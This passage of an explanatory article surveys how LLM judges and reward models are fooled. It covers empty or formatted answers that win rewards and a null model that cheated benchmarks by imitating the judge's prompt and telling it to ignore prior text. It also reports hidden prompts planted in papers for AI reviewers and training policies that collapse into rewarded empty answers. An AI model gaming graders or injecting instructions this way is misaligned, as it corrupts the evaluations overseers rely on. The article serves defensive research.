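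Lyu and colleagues tested two models released in 2026, using 471 mathematics problems and 14 strings. Qwen3.6-35B accepted a lone "{" on 84.7% of the problems but "Thought process:" on only 3.2%, so testing a grader with one or two phrases is not enough. Qwen3.8-27B accepted no string on more than 1.5% of the problems. The two models come from the same company and are similar in size, so a grader's family and release date don't reliably show whether it is safe. Neither study tested proprietary models, so it is unclear how the leading graders of 2026 would do.

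### Which empty answers a policy finds

Even if a grader accepts "{", a policy may almost never write it. Before any special preparation, the policy that Lyu and colleagues used, Qwen2.5-1.5B, produced one of their patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and training that started from a policy without planted patterns did not lead to exploitation within 300 steps. The researchers therefore planted the patterns in the examples on which they fine-tuned the policy before reinforcement learning. They predicted that the policy would first exploit the pattern with the greatest exposure:

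exposure = responses per step × share of responses with the pattern × grader's false positive rate for it

The number of rewards a pattern should earn per training step depends on how often the policy writes it and how often the judge accepts it. In one experiment, with Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, the policy wrote "{" in 2.5% of its responses and "Thought process:" in 0.7%. The judge accepted "{" 69% of the time and "Thought process:" 86% of the time. At 256 responses per step, "{" would earn about 4.3 rewards and "Thought process:" about 1.5. The policy exploited "{" first, both in this run and when the researchers repeated it. Once most answers were "{", "Thought process:" had the advantage because the judge accepted it more often, and it later replaced "{" in both runs.

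Across the main experiments, 12 runs ended in exploitation. The first pattern the policy exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false positive rate in only six. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where an accepted "{" was often the only rewarded answer in its group. These results come from one small policy with planted habits, and larger policies may find other patterns.

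### Grader size

Larger graders do not necessarily accept fewer empty answers. Zhao and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen2.5. The smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, accepted the fewest, but on ordinary answers it agreed with GPT-4o only slightly more often than chance. Acceptance of empty answers rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. For Llama-3, size made almost no difference.

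Training a model to check answers can matter more than its size. xVerify-0.5B-I was trained for this task and is as small as the smallest Qwen2.5 model. In tests by Lyu and colleagues, it accepted each of the 14 strings on at most 0.4% of problems. Its balanced accuracy on ordinary answers (the average of its accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones) was 98.5%.

### Judging step by step, with a vote

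A natural remedy is to make the judge reason before giving a verdict. Zhao and colleagues asked four judges to explain their comparison step by step, ran each judge five times on every response, and took the majority verdict. The table shows the average false positive rate for the ten empty answers, first with a direct one-word verdict and then with reasoning and a vote.

| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
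|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6% → 95.5% | 78.7% → 81.0% | 54.0% → 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8% → 87.6% | 22.1% → 51.6% | 3.9% → 4.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 83.4% → 96.7% | 87.7% → 82.8% | 89.1% → 57.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 79.1% → 77.9% | 85.6% → 42.5% | 82.0% → 7.9% |

The effect depended on the judge and the questions. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the safer judges when it answered directly, became one of the worst on grade-school arithmetic. On the general-knowledge questions of Multi-subject RLVR, the same method cut the rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 51.4% to 5.3% but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 9.0% to 34.6%.

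The experiment changed the reasoning and the vote at the same time, so it can't separate their effects. A vote alone can make matters worse, because it makes the judge's more likely verdict even more likely. If a judge has a 60% chance of accepting an empty answer each time, and the five verdicts are independent, the majority accepts it 68% of the time. If the chance is 20%, the majority accepts it only 6% of the time.

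### Leaving out the question

Removing the question from the prompt was simpler and worked much better on mathematics. When Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-72B only the response and the reference answer, the rate at which it accepted empty answers fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH and from 54.0% to zero on AIME. The rate barely fell on NaturalReasoning, where the judge still accepted half of the empty answers. The researchers recommend leaving out the question for mathematics but advise caution in other subjects, because a judge often needs the question to tell whether two answers mean the same thing.

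Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt is not a dependable fix, even for mathematics. Lyu and colleagues did this for several judges, and one of them, Qwen3.6-35B, still accepted "{" on most problems. Qwen2.5-7B accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of their problems, but on only 12% of MATH problems in the earlier question-free test. The two tests used different problems and differently worded prompts, and the wording may account for much of the gap. The prompt with the 86% rate did worse even though it told the judge to reject nonsensical answers.

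### Why a grader accepts an empty answer

Zhao and colleagues hypothesize that large judges solve the question themselves and then compare their own solution, instead of the response, with the reference answer. An empty response would then pass whenever the judge could solve the problem. The researchers sometimes saw Claude 4 do this, but rarely other models. They also hypothesize that the smallest models may reject anything that looks different from the reference, while slightly larger ones may accept anything loosely related to it.

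An empty answer may pass when the judge solves the problem itself and arrives at the reference answer. This would explain the sharp drop on mathematics when the question is removed, because the judge can then no longer solve the problem. It would also explain why, with step-by-step reasoning and a vote, all four judges accepted the most empty answers on grade-school arithmetic, fewer on high-school problems and the fewest on competition problems.

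*Judging Against the Reference* provides further, indirect evidence. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told judges to grade by the reference they were given. GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% on a set of science questions. Judges often rejected answers that matched the new reference. The loss almost disappeared when the new reference matched what the judge already believed, so judges do sometimes put their own answer ahead of the one supplied. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step made the loss on the science questions larger. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%, so some later models may be much less prone to this. The study did not include empty answers.

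But judges solving the problems themselves can't be the whole explanation. When Llama-3-70B gave direct verdicts, it accepted empty answers on 89% of AIME problems, and a model of that generation could hardly have solved so many competition problems without writing out its working. The judges that accepted "{" had no problem to solve, because they weren't shown a question.

Li and colleagues observed a different mechanism in General-Verifier. When a solution broke off before reaching an answer, the verifier generated the missing answer itself and then marked it correct.

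A judge might also mistake the reference answer for the response's answer. In the prompt that Zhao and colleagues gave to general-purpose models, the reference comes directly after the response. If the response is blank or contains only "Solution", the first answer that follows is the correct one. This could explain why some judges accept empty answers without seeing the question, but it is speculation that none of these studies tested.

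### Training a grader to reject openings

Zhao and colleagues found that extra training can remove most of the weakness. They sampled 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 graded answers and had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each. They kept only the first sentence of each solution, which typically restated the task ("To solve the problem, we need to find the mode, median, and average…"), and labelled it wrong. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on the combined 180,000 examples to produce two graders called Master-RMs. None of the ten test answers appeared in the training data.

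The smaller Master-RM accepted the ten answers on 0.1% of questions on average and 2.9% at worst. The larger one averaged 0.8%, with a worst case of 5.4%. Much of the improvement came from the original 160,000 examples. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 12.6% with no grader training and 1.1% after other researchers trained it on those examples alone. Adding the truncated solutions mainly improved the worst case, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%.

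On ordinary answers, the smaller Master-RM agreed with human annotators about as well as the version trained without the truncated solutions (kappa of 0.90 against 0.91), so the graders were not rejecting everything.

The problem first appeared in a training run, but Zhao and colleagues do not report a run that uses the repaired grader. A grader that rarely accepts ten fixed answers may still accept another that a policy finds during training. The added examples also cover only the openings of solutions. The researchers leave to future work the phrases that usually come later, such as a model saying that it is checking its result.

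Li and colleagues tested a Master-RM on strings found by automatic search. It accepted at least one of these strings on 2% to 10% of questions, depending on the benchmark, but almost never accepted any of the original ten. It still did far better than the untrained judges, most of which accepted at least one string on nearly every question.

### A constant answer designed to win

A null model is a program that returns the same text whatever the question. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues entered a null model in three popular benchmarks and compared its scores with those of the best verified models at the time. The judge in all three was GPT-4-1106-Preview, a model from November 2023.

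| Benchmark | What the score measures | Null model | Best verified model in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Win rate against GPT-4, adjusted for length | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | Win rate against an older GPT-4 | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench | Average mark out of 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The null model's answer is a borderline case. It is degenerate because it has no task content, but its makers wrote it to deceive the judge. They first tried simpler fixed answers, such as a statement that the response met every criterion and deserved a high rating. These won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. Judges may spot an empty answer more easily when they compare two answers side by side, because the other answer usually contains real work. However, the judges and tasks here differ too much from those of Zhao and colleagues to be sure.

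The successful text imitated the layout of the judge's prompt. On AlpacaEval, it appeared to close the space reserved for the answer, then added an instruction to ignore what came before, followed by a fake task. The fake task's instruction was to output nothing, and both of its fake answers were blank. The judge tended to choose the first of these seemingly identical answers, so the researchers arranged the labels to make that choice count as a win for the null model. They also adapted the trick to work when the benchmark swapped the order of the answers.

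This text alone achieved an adjusted win rate of 76.8%, compared with 59.5% before adjustment. AlpacaEval had introduced the adjustment to stop models from winning with long answers, but it raised the null model's score because its answer was short. The researchers raised the adjusted rate to 86.5% by adding a prefix of apparent gibberish, which they found by making random changes and keeping those that increased the judge's preference for the null model. They ran this search on public questions from another dataset, so they did not need to know the benchmark's questions.

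The hand-written text hardly worked on judges from the Llama-3 family. It won 2.9% of comparisons judged by the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.4% of those judged by the 70-billion-parameter model. Zheng and colleagues suggest that these models may have been too weak at following instructions for the text to work. Tuning the text with a search against each judge raised the win rates to about 95%.

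Two simple defences failed. The first was to keep the exact wording of the judge's prompt secret, but a prefix found using paraphrased prompts still won 92.1% of comparisons under the official prompt, with Llama-3-8B as the judge. The second was to filter out improbable text, but the hand-written answer passed because it was no more improbable than some of GPT-4's ordinary responses.

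## Answers written to deceive the grader

An adversarial answer is one that a person or a search procedure chose because it raises the grader's score, not because it does the task. An answer's appearance therefore doesn't determine whether it is adversarial. A blank page from a student who ran out of time is degenerate but not adversarial, while the same page is adversarial if the student hands it in after learning that the grader gives blanks full marks.

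Some adversarial answers come from an outside author who wants a high score, such as a company entering a benchmark or a scientist whose paper a model may review. This author can study the grader and write anything. A policy in training has no plan to deceive the grader, and training can only reinforce deceptive answers that the policy already produces occasionally.

A text's perplexity can be used to estimate how often a policy would write it. A perplexity of 10 means that a language model gave the text's tokens (words or word fragments) an average probability of 1 in 10, using the geometric mean. A three-token string with that perplexity therefore has a probability of 1 in 10³, and one with a perplexity of a million has a probability of 1 in 10¹⁸. In a training run with 8,000 answers, the policy would write the first string about eight times and almost certainly never write the second.

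Li and colleagues measured the perplexity of strings that fool judges. Strings from a standard gradient-based search had perplexities between 10⁶ and 10⁸. With their own method, AdvJudge-Zero, the most natural string for each question had a perplexity between 1 and 100. An outside author can use either kind, but a policy is likely to produce only the natural kind by chance.

### One channel for instructions and answers

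In *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a survey of 45 studies, Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026) define a judge as a function of two inputs: the samples to grade and the context, which includes the instructions and criteria. A language model receives both as a single run of text. Only the layout and wording show where the instructions stop and the answer begins, so an answer that imitates the layout or gives orders of its own can affect the verdict in the way that instructions do. A program that compares two numbers does not have this weakness, because it never treats the answer as an instruction. (Someone who controls the context can edit the rubric instead, as Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, showed.)

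The verdict itself may also rest on one small number. A judge that replies only YES or NO computes a score, z, for each possible next token. Li and colleagues write the margin between the two verdicts as

F = z_No − z_Yes

The judge rejects an answer when its margin, F, is positive and accepts it when F is negative. Any text in the answer can affect F, including text that has nothing to do with correctness. Suppose a wrong answer has a margin of 3, and adding a phrase lowers it by 4. The judge now accepts the answer even though it is still wrong. An accuracy test would not reveal this risk, because it records that the judge rejected the original answer but not the size of the margin.

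### Phrases that raise any answer's score

In an early study, *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) looked for a single phrase that would raise the score of any text when added to the end. They ran the search on FlanT5-xl, a small open model with 3 billion parameters, using only 40 summaries and 24 dialogue replies. Adding four words raised the model's average score for overall quality from 3.73 to 4.74 out of 5 for summaries, and from 2.93 to 4.63 for replies.

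Some of the phrases also worked on models that the researchers had not used to find them. Phrases that raised scores for how well a reply continued a conversation transferred to Llama-2, Mistral and GPT-3.5. Phrases that raised scores for overall quality transferred less well to the stronger models, and the results for summaries were mixed. A writer may be able to deceive a grader without having access to it, though success is far from certain.

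Graders were much harder to deceive when they compared two texts than when they scored one. When FlanT5-xl compared pairs, phrases found specifically for that task raised a text's average chance of winning from 50% to between 51% and 57%. Raina and colleagues suggest that the effect was small because the phrase has to work against whatever text appears beside it. But pairwise comparison protects less well against a carefully designed answer than against simple phrases. For example, the null model described earlier won most of its comparisons against real answers.

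The researchers also tried to detect the phrases by their high perplexity. On test sets in which half the texts contained a phrase, they reported F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of about 0.70 to 0.82. These scores are weaker than they look, because flagging every text would score 0.67. The best detector's precision and recall imply that it flagged about 23% of the clean texts. If only one text in 100 contained a phrase, about 96% of the texts it flagged would be clean.

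### Instructions hidden in the graded text

In scientific peer review, some authors have tried to influence an automated grader. In 2026, Nick Brown, a researcher who looks for problems in published papers, found an instruction to an AI reviewer inside a figure in a preprint. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026), the text was tiny and matched the colour of the graph, so a person would be unlikely to see it, but a language model given the file could still read it. Brown found it by searching the file for a single word, and said that the text box was missing from the journal version.

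The paper appeared in *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering*. Its publisher, Taylor & Francis, investigated and retracted it for breaching editorial policies, as Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026) reports. The authors confirmed they had inserted the instructions, according to Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026).

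*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) had already identified 18 preprints with similar instructions and warned that authors could remove the instructions before publication. One defence is that the instructions are traps for reviewers who improperly use AI. The audit rejects this because the instructions consistently favoured the authors. A request for something harmless, such as an unusual word in the review, would catch such reviewers just as well.

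It is less clear how well hidden instructions work. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested a simple one on GPT-4o and found no clear benefit. The model already reviewed the papers favourably, and it still listed their weaknesses when instructed to leave them out. But *SafeReview* (2026) found that hidden instructions raised the average rating across several AI reviewers from 5.72 to 7.33. The increase was 4.26 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and only 0.31 for DeepReviewer-14B, a model built for reviewing. Even DeepReviewer was vulnerable to an attacker trained against it.

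These differences make it risky to generalise from one grader to another. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested 15 kinds of attack on judges and found no model family robust to all of them. Most conferences forbid hidden instructions and reject papers found to contain them, according to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026). The threat of rejection may deter scientists, who have reputations to lose, but it can't deter a policy, which learns only from the reward.

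### Searching for text that a policy might write

Li and colleagues' AdvJudge-Zero is meant to find a judge's weaknesses before a policy does. It uses a language model to predict how a solution is likely to begin, collects continuations of up to seven tokens, and keeps those that change the judge's verdict from NO to YES. It needs no list of known tricks, and because the strings come from a language model's own predictions, a policy might plausibly write them too.

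The researchers first submitted each string as the entire answer, testing six general-purpose judges on four benchmarks. The false positive rate exceeded 90% in 22 of the 24 judge-benchmark combinations and was 69% and 79% in the other two.

These rates count a question as a failure if any string in a large pool works on it. For Llama-3.3-70B on MATH, the rate was 99.9% with a pool of 936 strings. The most widely effective string alone worked on 32.7% of questions, and the top 70 together worked on 71.0%. Across all judges and benchmarks, the median rate for a single string was 30.3%. That is still very high for text with no solution in it, but a policy that settled on a typical string would be rewarded on only about a third of questions.

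### Replacing an answer and adding to it

Submitting a string alone tests whether the judge will accept an answer with no content. Someone who has written a wrong solution, or a policy that still tries to solve problems, would be more likely to add the string to an attempt than to submit it alone. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the string at the end of a wrong answer. The table gives average false positive rates over the four benchmarks, again counting a question as a false positive if any string worked.

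| Judge | String replaces the answer | String follows a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | 86.3% | 58.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 90.6% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100.0% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100.0% | 8.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.8% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.6% | 3.5% |
| Master-RM | 5.8% | 0.0% |

Without a string, the judges accepted at most 2% of the wrong answers. The gap between the columns most likely arises because a judge can compare a wrong answer with the reference. If the response is 17 and the reference is 42, the mismatch is visible even with the string attached, whereas a string alone contains no answer to compare. The gap may be somewhat exaggerated for several judges, because the second test used fewer strings for them, and most of its results come from only 50 questions per benchmark.

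Master-RM, the grader retrained on the openings of solutions, did well on both tests. Omni-Judge, a grader trained for mathematics, did worst on the more realistic test, so specialised training does not guarantee protection against deceptive answers.

The strings can also fool graders that score on a scale. Li and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to find strings, then tried them on a 70-billion-parameter reward model that scores answers from 1 to 5. They tested 100 answers that should have scored poorly. Without any string, the reward model gave 37.7% of them a score of at least 4. With the best string of each length, that share averaged 80.9%.

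### What policies found in training

Neither test shows whether a policy would find these weaknesses unaided. Li and colleagues therefore trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, with GRPO and Qwen3-30B as the judge, without giving the policy any deceptive strings. Each run used 500 mathematics problems and produced 8,000 answers. They repeated the training ten times with different random seeds, then did the same with a hardened judge trained to reject the strings.

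A run counted as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong answers. The accuracy figures come from a rough check for the reference answer in the response.

| | MATH, original judge | MATH, hardened judge | GSM8K, original judge | GSM8K, hardened judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean false positives per run | 655 | 42 | 665 | 27 |
| Median false positives per run | 168 | 40 | 86 | 17 |
| Collapsed runs | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
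| Precision | 52.5% | 87.9% | 78.6% | 96.7% |
| True accuracy | 15.4% | 19.0% | 6.2% | 12.8% |

With the original judge, the medians are much lower than the means because a few runs went very badly. In one GSM8K run, the judge accepted 5,629 wrong answers. Much of the outcome depended on chance. The same policy, judge and problems produced a collapse in some runs and not in others, so a designer can learn little about a judge from a single run without a collapse.

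Policies mostly exploited the judge more simply than the search had, by giving empty answers. These made up 88% of the 13,190 false positives in the 20 runs with the original judge. In one run, the policy wrote coherent solutions for about 150 steps, then shorter and shorter ones, and by step 170 it wrote nothing. A few hundred other outputs imitated the text that introduces an AI assistant or opens its turn in a conversation, as strings from the search often did.

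The hardened judge accepted only 74 empty answers across its 20 runs. Its training had included many short strings with no solution in them, which apparently taught it to reject empty answers too.

Even with the hardened judge, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 words on average in two of the ten MATH runs, compared with five runs with the original judge. The hardened judge no longer rewarded empty answers, but GRPO can't correct a policy once all its answers are empty, so a better grader may come too late.

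Li and colleagues also tested a larger policy, Qwen2.5-7B, against the original judge. Three runs produced 96, 164 and 191 false positives, all below the threshold for collapse. This fits the earlier argument that a policy exploits a grader less when it can earn rewards with correct answers. But when General-Verifier was the grader, all five runs with the small policy collapsed. General-Verifier writes out its reasoning before its verdict, so this format is not enough to prevent exploitation.

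These experiments cover only mathematics, mainly with a very small policy model. They are good evidence that a judge's weaknesses can ruin training and that hardening the judge can help, but collapse rates may be very different for the much larger models that companies train.

### Why the training examples must vary

To help a judge resist deception, Li and colleagues trained it on 10,000 examples. Half were correct answers with casual introductions, which the judge had to accept. The rest were split about equally among deceptive strings alone, ordinary wrong answers, and deceptive strings inside plausible solutions. The correct answers and ordinary wrong answers make it harder for the judge to succeed just by looking for suspicious text.

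They then tested the judge on strings from model families that the training had not covered. For Qwen3-30B, the share of questions on which at least one new string worked fell from 98.3% to 0.4%, and the judge still accepted nearly all correct answers. The same method failed on Omni-Judge, which learned to reject the strings it had trained on, but the share for new strings rose slightly, from 30.4% to 32.3%.

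The researchers traced the failure to a lack of variety in Omni-Judge's 265 training strings. They sorted the strings into nine kinds, such as fake conversation markers and fake headings for the reference answer. Two kinds made up 230 of the strings, and five kinds had only two examples each. When the researchers gave every kind equal weight, the rate for new strings fell to 10.0%.

| Strings used to harden Omni-Judge | Questions on which a new string worked |
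|---|---|
| None | 30.4% |
| All 265, chosen at random | 32.3% |
| All 265, with equal weight for each kind | 10.0% |
| The 10 that had fooled judges most often | 98.2% |
| 10 spread across the nine kinds | 4.0% |
| 20 spread less evenly | 12.5% |
| 50, of which most came from two kinds | 99.9% |

Omni-Judge did far worse after training on the ten most effective strings than with no hardening, but training on ten varied strings gave one of the best results. Training on only five strings did even better, with a 1.3% error rate on new strings, but the judge then rejected 16.5% of correct answers. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance. The effect also depends on the judge, since the number of strings made almost no difference for a grader based on Qwen2.5-7B.

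The training runs with Qwen3-30B do not test whether variety helps, because the hardened version of that model used randomly chosen strings. Policy training with Omni-Judge did not collapse, even with the unhardened version. The small policy never wrote the kind of text that judge was vulnerable to.

A second search tested the hardened judges more severely with 3,954 new strings. At least one string fooled Qwen3-30B on 10.3% of questions, and at least one fooled the version of Omni-Judge trained with equal weights on 12.3%. Hardening had clearly helped, but the earlier figure of 0.4% for Qwen3-30B was too low. When the researchers instead searched using the hardened judges' own predictions, they found nothing that fooled Qwen3-30B or this version of Omni-Judge. The Qwen2.5-7B grader accepted 18 of 685 candidates, 15 of which contained a false reference answer that imitated the prompt's layout.

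General-Verifier had a similar weakness. It had accepted strings from the original search on fewer than 4% of questions, but texts written to imitate its prompt fooled it on 32% of MATH questions. A grader's low error rate on one kind of attack is therefore weak evidence that it will resist another kind.

### When filtering the input helps

Adding a filter takes less work than retraining the judge. For example, a filter can remove conversation markers from answers, since genuine answers don't have to contain them. These markers are special tokens that show a model where one speaker's turn ends and the next begins.

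Li and colleagues tested how much of each judge's weakness came from such text by removing every string that contained a marker, a speaker's name, a heading such as "answer", or a verdict word such as "yes". The remaining strings worked on only 1.4% of questions for Omni-Judge, down from 30.4%, but still worked on 94.5% for Qwen3-30B, down from 98.3%.

Most of the strings that fooled Omni-Judge depended on recognisable markers, which a filter can remove. Qwen3-30B also accepted a single everyday word as the whole answer on 50% to 87% of questions, depending on the benchmark. A filter that deleted such words would damage honest answers. The researchers also tested a filter that stripped markers and tidied spacing before the text reached Qwen3-30B, but it did not reduce the rate at which the model was fooled, which was 96% without the filter and 97% with it.

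A filter can remove markers, and perhaps text that a human reader can't see, whichever judge is used. But only hardening the judge can stop it from accepting ordinary words as a solution.

### Adversarial training of reward models

Reward models have no single reference answer to compare with, so it is harder to tell which of their high scores are mistakes. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) looked for these mistakes by training a policy to write answers that one reward model, the target, scored above average and another scored very low. An answer that two good reward models score so differently is probably unusual and bad.

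Human annotators compared the policy's answers with ordinary ones, without knowing which method had produced each. An attack succeeded if the target reward model scored the deceptive answer higher but the annotators preferred the ordinary one. The success rate was 100% for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, 83% for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward and 79% for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. Replacing words with synonyms, an older form of attack, succeeded at most 20% of the time.

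Each target had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that repeated the question, the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and the largest model to answers without punctuation. Answers that fooled one Nemotron model did not fool the other, so a designer can't assume that a list of known tricks covers a new reward model's weaknesses.

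The researchers then added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each ranking an ordinary answer above a deceptive one, and trained a new reward model. They attacked the new model and repeated the process. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Policies trained with the resulting reward models kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as policies trained with a conventional one. In experiments that used another reward model as the measure of truth, the best score that policies reached rose only slightly, and the main benefit was that performance took longer to decline.

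The change raised the score on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test for reward models, only from 83.3% to 84.0%. Adding more than about 1,000 deceptive examples made the trained policies worse, and Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the examples were too alike. That would match what happened to Omni-Judge.

The method has two main drawbacks. The full process took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for conventional training, and it misses answers that fool both reward models, since these cause no disagreement. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) describes an attack that needs no second model and isn't limited to natural language. A reward model that withstands Bukharin and colleagues' attack may therefore still fail against an outside attacker who can see its scores.

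## Polished answers that are wrong or unhelpful

Many of the answers that graders overrate are full attempts at the task, written without intent to deceive. Their length, layout, confidence or familiar style earns marks that their content does not deserve. For example, a student might hand in six neat pages with the physics wrong, or a chatbot might put a false claim about a medicine in the middle of a tidy list of true ones.

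Polished answers are harder to catch than a lone colon because the features that earn extra marks often do make an answer better. A longer answer can be more complete, and headings help readers find things. Polish is also easier for a policy to learn than an odd string such as "{". Some of the policy's answers are already longer or more heavily formatted than others, so training only has to reinforce those, but the policy may never produce the odd string at all.

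### When a preference for length or layout is an error

A judge that prefers longer answers is mistaken only if the extra length adds nothing. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five language models pairs of answers to compare. In 50 pairs, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but no better, so a fair judge would declare a tie. In 25 more, the shorter answer broke off early, so a fair judge would choose the longer one. All five models chose the complete answer over the broken-off one 88% to 100% of the time, but three also favoured the padded answers in the first set.

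Layout had a bigger effect than length. Four of the five models usually chose answers with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, over plain prose with the same content. Two people who compared 30 of these pairs chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while the four models chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Thirty pairs give only a rough estimate of human preference, but the rates for most of the models were far from that estimate.

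It is harder to say whether a judge is wrong when most readers prefer the same answers it does. Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg. One answer gives the times for soft and hard eggs in two lines. The other adds headings, a history of the egg timer and a friendly closing remark to the same times. Most people who see the two side by side choose the longer one. A judge that agrees with them is right if it is meant to predict which answer people will pick, but wrong if it is meant to measure how well an answer helps someone boil an egg. The designer has to decide what the score should measure, because testing the judge can't settle that.

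A judge that rewards formatting much more than readers value it is a problem even for a designer who only wants to please readers. Training also changes the answers. Readers may prefer 300 words to 30, but a policy trained with a judge that always rewards longer answers may eventually write 3,000.

### Measuring the effect of length

Estimates of length bias depend heavily on the method. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models as judges on 2,391 pairs of answers from the benchmark MT-Bench. The judges included leading models from early 2026, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. For every judge, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011, which is practically zero.

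All five of Soumik's judges were among the 21. In the table, a preference of +0.44 means the share of verdicts for the longer answer was 44 percentage points higher than for the shorter one.

| Judge | Preference for the padded answer (Soumik) | Preference for markdown (Soumik) | Correlation of length with verdict (Norman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 | 0.001 |
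| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 | 0.004 |

The results differ because the two studies measured different things. Norman and colleagues measured the correlation between length and winning, whatever its cause. That correlation can be close to zero even for a judge that favors padding, if the long answers in the set are often worse in other ways. Soumik held the content fixed, which isolates the effect of padding, but used only 50 artificial pairs. The low correlations are therefore weak evidence that newer judges would not reward a policy that learned to pad its answers.

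A third measure uses the correct verdicts. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines length bias as

length bias = accuracy when the better answer is longer − accuracy when the better answer is shorter

If a judge is right 90% of the time when the better answer is longer and 60% of the time when it is shorter, its length bias is 30 percentage points. Choosing a longer answer because it is better does not add to the judge's bias score.

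The same paper found that judges of answers about images favoured the more informative answer even when it was wrong. The judges' accuracy was above 65% on the original data, where the more informative answer was the worse one in 32% of pairs. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to just above chance. A policy that learns to write informative but wrong answers would also raise that share, so the judge would become less accurate as training went on.

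### Length-controlled scores

A benchmark can correct for length after the judge has given its verdicts. Soumik credits Dubois and colleagues (2024) with introducing the length-controlled win rate, the adjusted score that AlpacaEval reports. The method fits a formula that predicts how likely a model's answer is to beat the baseline's answer. In simplified form, it is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bL + cH

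where p is the probability of winning, a is the model's general advantage over the baseline, L is the difference in length and H is the difficulty of the question. Once the formula fits the judge's verdicts, the benchmark sets L to zero, recalculates the probability for each question and takes the average. The result estimates how often the model would have won if its answers had been as long as the baseline's.

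Suppose a model wins 65% of its comparisons, or log-odds of about 0.62. If the length term accounts for 0.40 of that, removing it leaves 0.22, which is an adjusted win rate of about 55%.

The length correction treats the effect of length as separate from the effect of quality. It can therefore unfairly lower the score of a model whose answers are longer because they cover more, or raise the score of one whose answers are short because they contain nothing, as happened with the null model on AlpacaEval.

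The formula also covers only the features that someone thought to include. Arena-Hard's style control version adds layout features such as headings and lists, but it has no term for false claims or unjustified confidence. The correction changes the benchmark's score but not the judge, so a policy that trains against the same judge still earns rewards for padding unless the designer also corrects the training rewards.

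### Self-preference

Judges may also favour their own answers, perhaps because the style is familiar. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) describes earlier work in which models that were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more, and fine-tuning strengthened both tendencies. This preference is an error only when the judge's own answer isn't better, which *Breaking the Mirror* checks using verdicts from models that wrote neither answer.

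More recent evidence suggests that much of judges' measured preference for their own answers comes from uncertainty rather than favouritism. A judge that can't solve a problem is likely to answer it wrongly and to judge other answers to it badly, so it may choose its own wrong answer because it is unsure. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated the experiments of four well-known papers with a control group of matched answers. Uncertainty accounted for about 90% of the measured self-preference on average, and half of the reported effects lost statistical significance. Some bias remained, and there was little evidence that asking judges to reason step by step reduced it.

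A designer should therefore probably worry more about layout, where the effect is large even when the content is identical.

### Graders of reasoning steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, so polished writing should inflate its scores less easily. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested three such graders for mathematics, two from Skywork and one from Qwen.

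When a language model rephrased ordinary solutions, or made them wordier or more concise, the average scores from the two larger graders changed by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The graders sometimes penalized errors in reasoning too lightly. Inserting an unfounded assumption lowered the Qwen grader's average score by 0.78, but the larger Skywork grader's by only 0.15.

The researchers then used GRPO to train a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on AIME 2024 problems, with the step grader's score as the only reward. With the smaller Skywork grader, the score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but the policy never got more than about 4% of the problems right.

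To find out how much of the gain came from style, they rephrased the trained policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics, then graded the rephrased versions.

| Solutions to AIME 2025 problems | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
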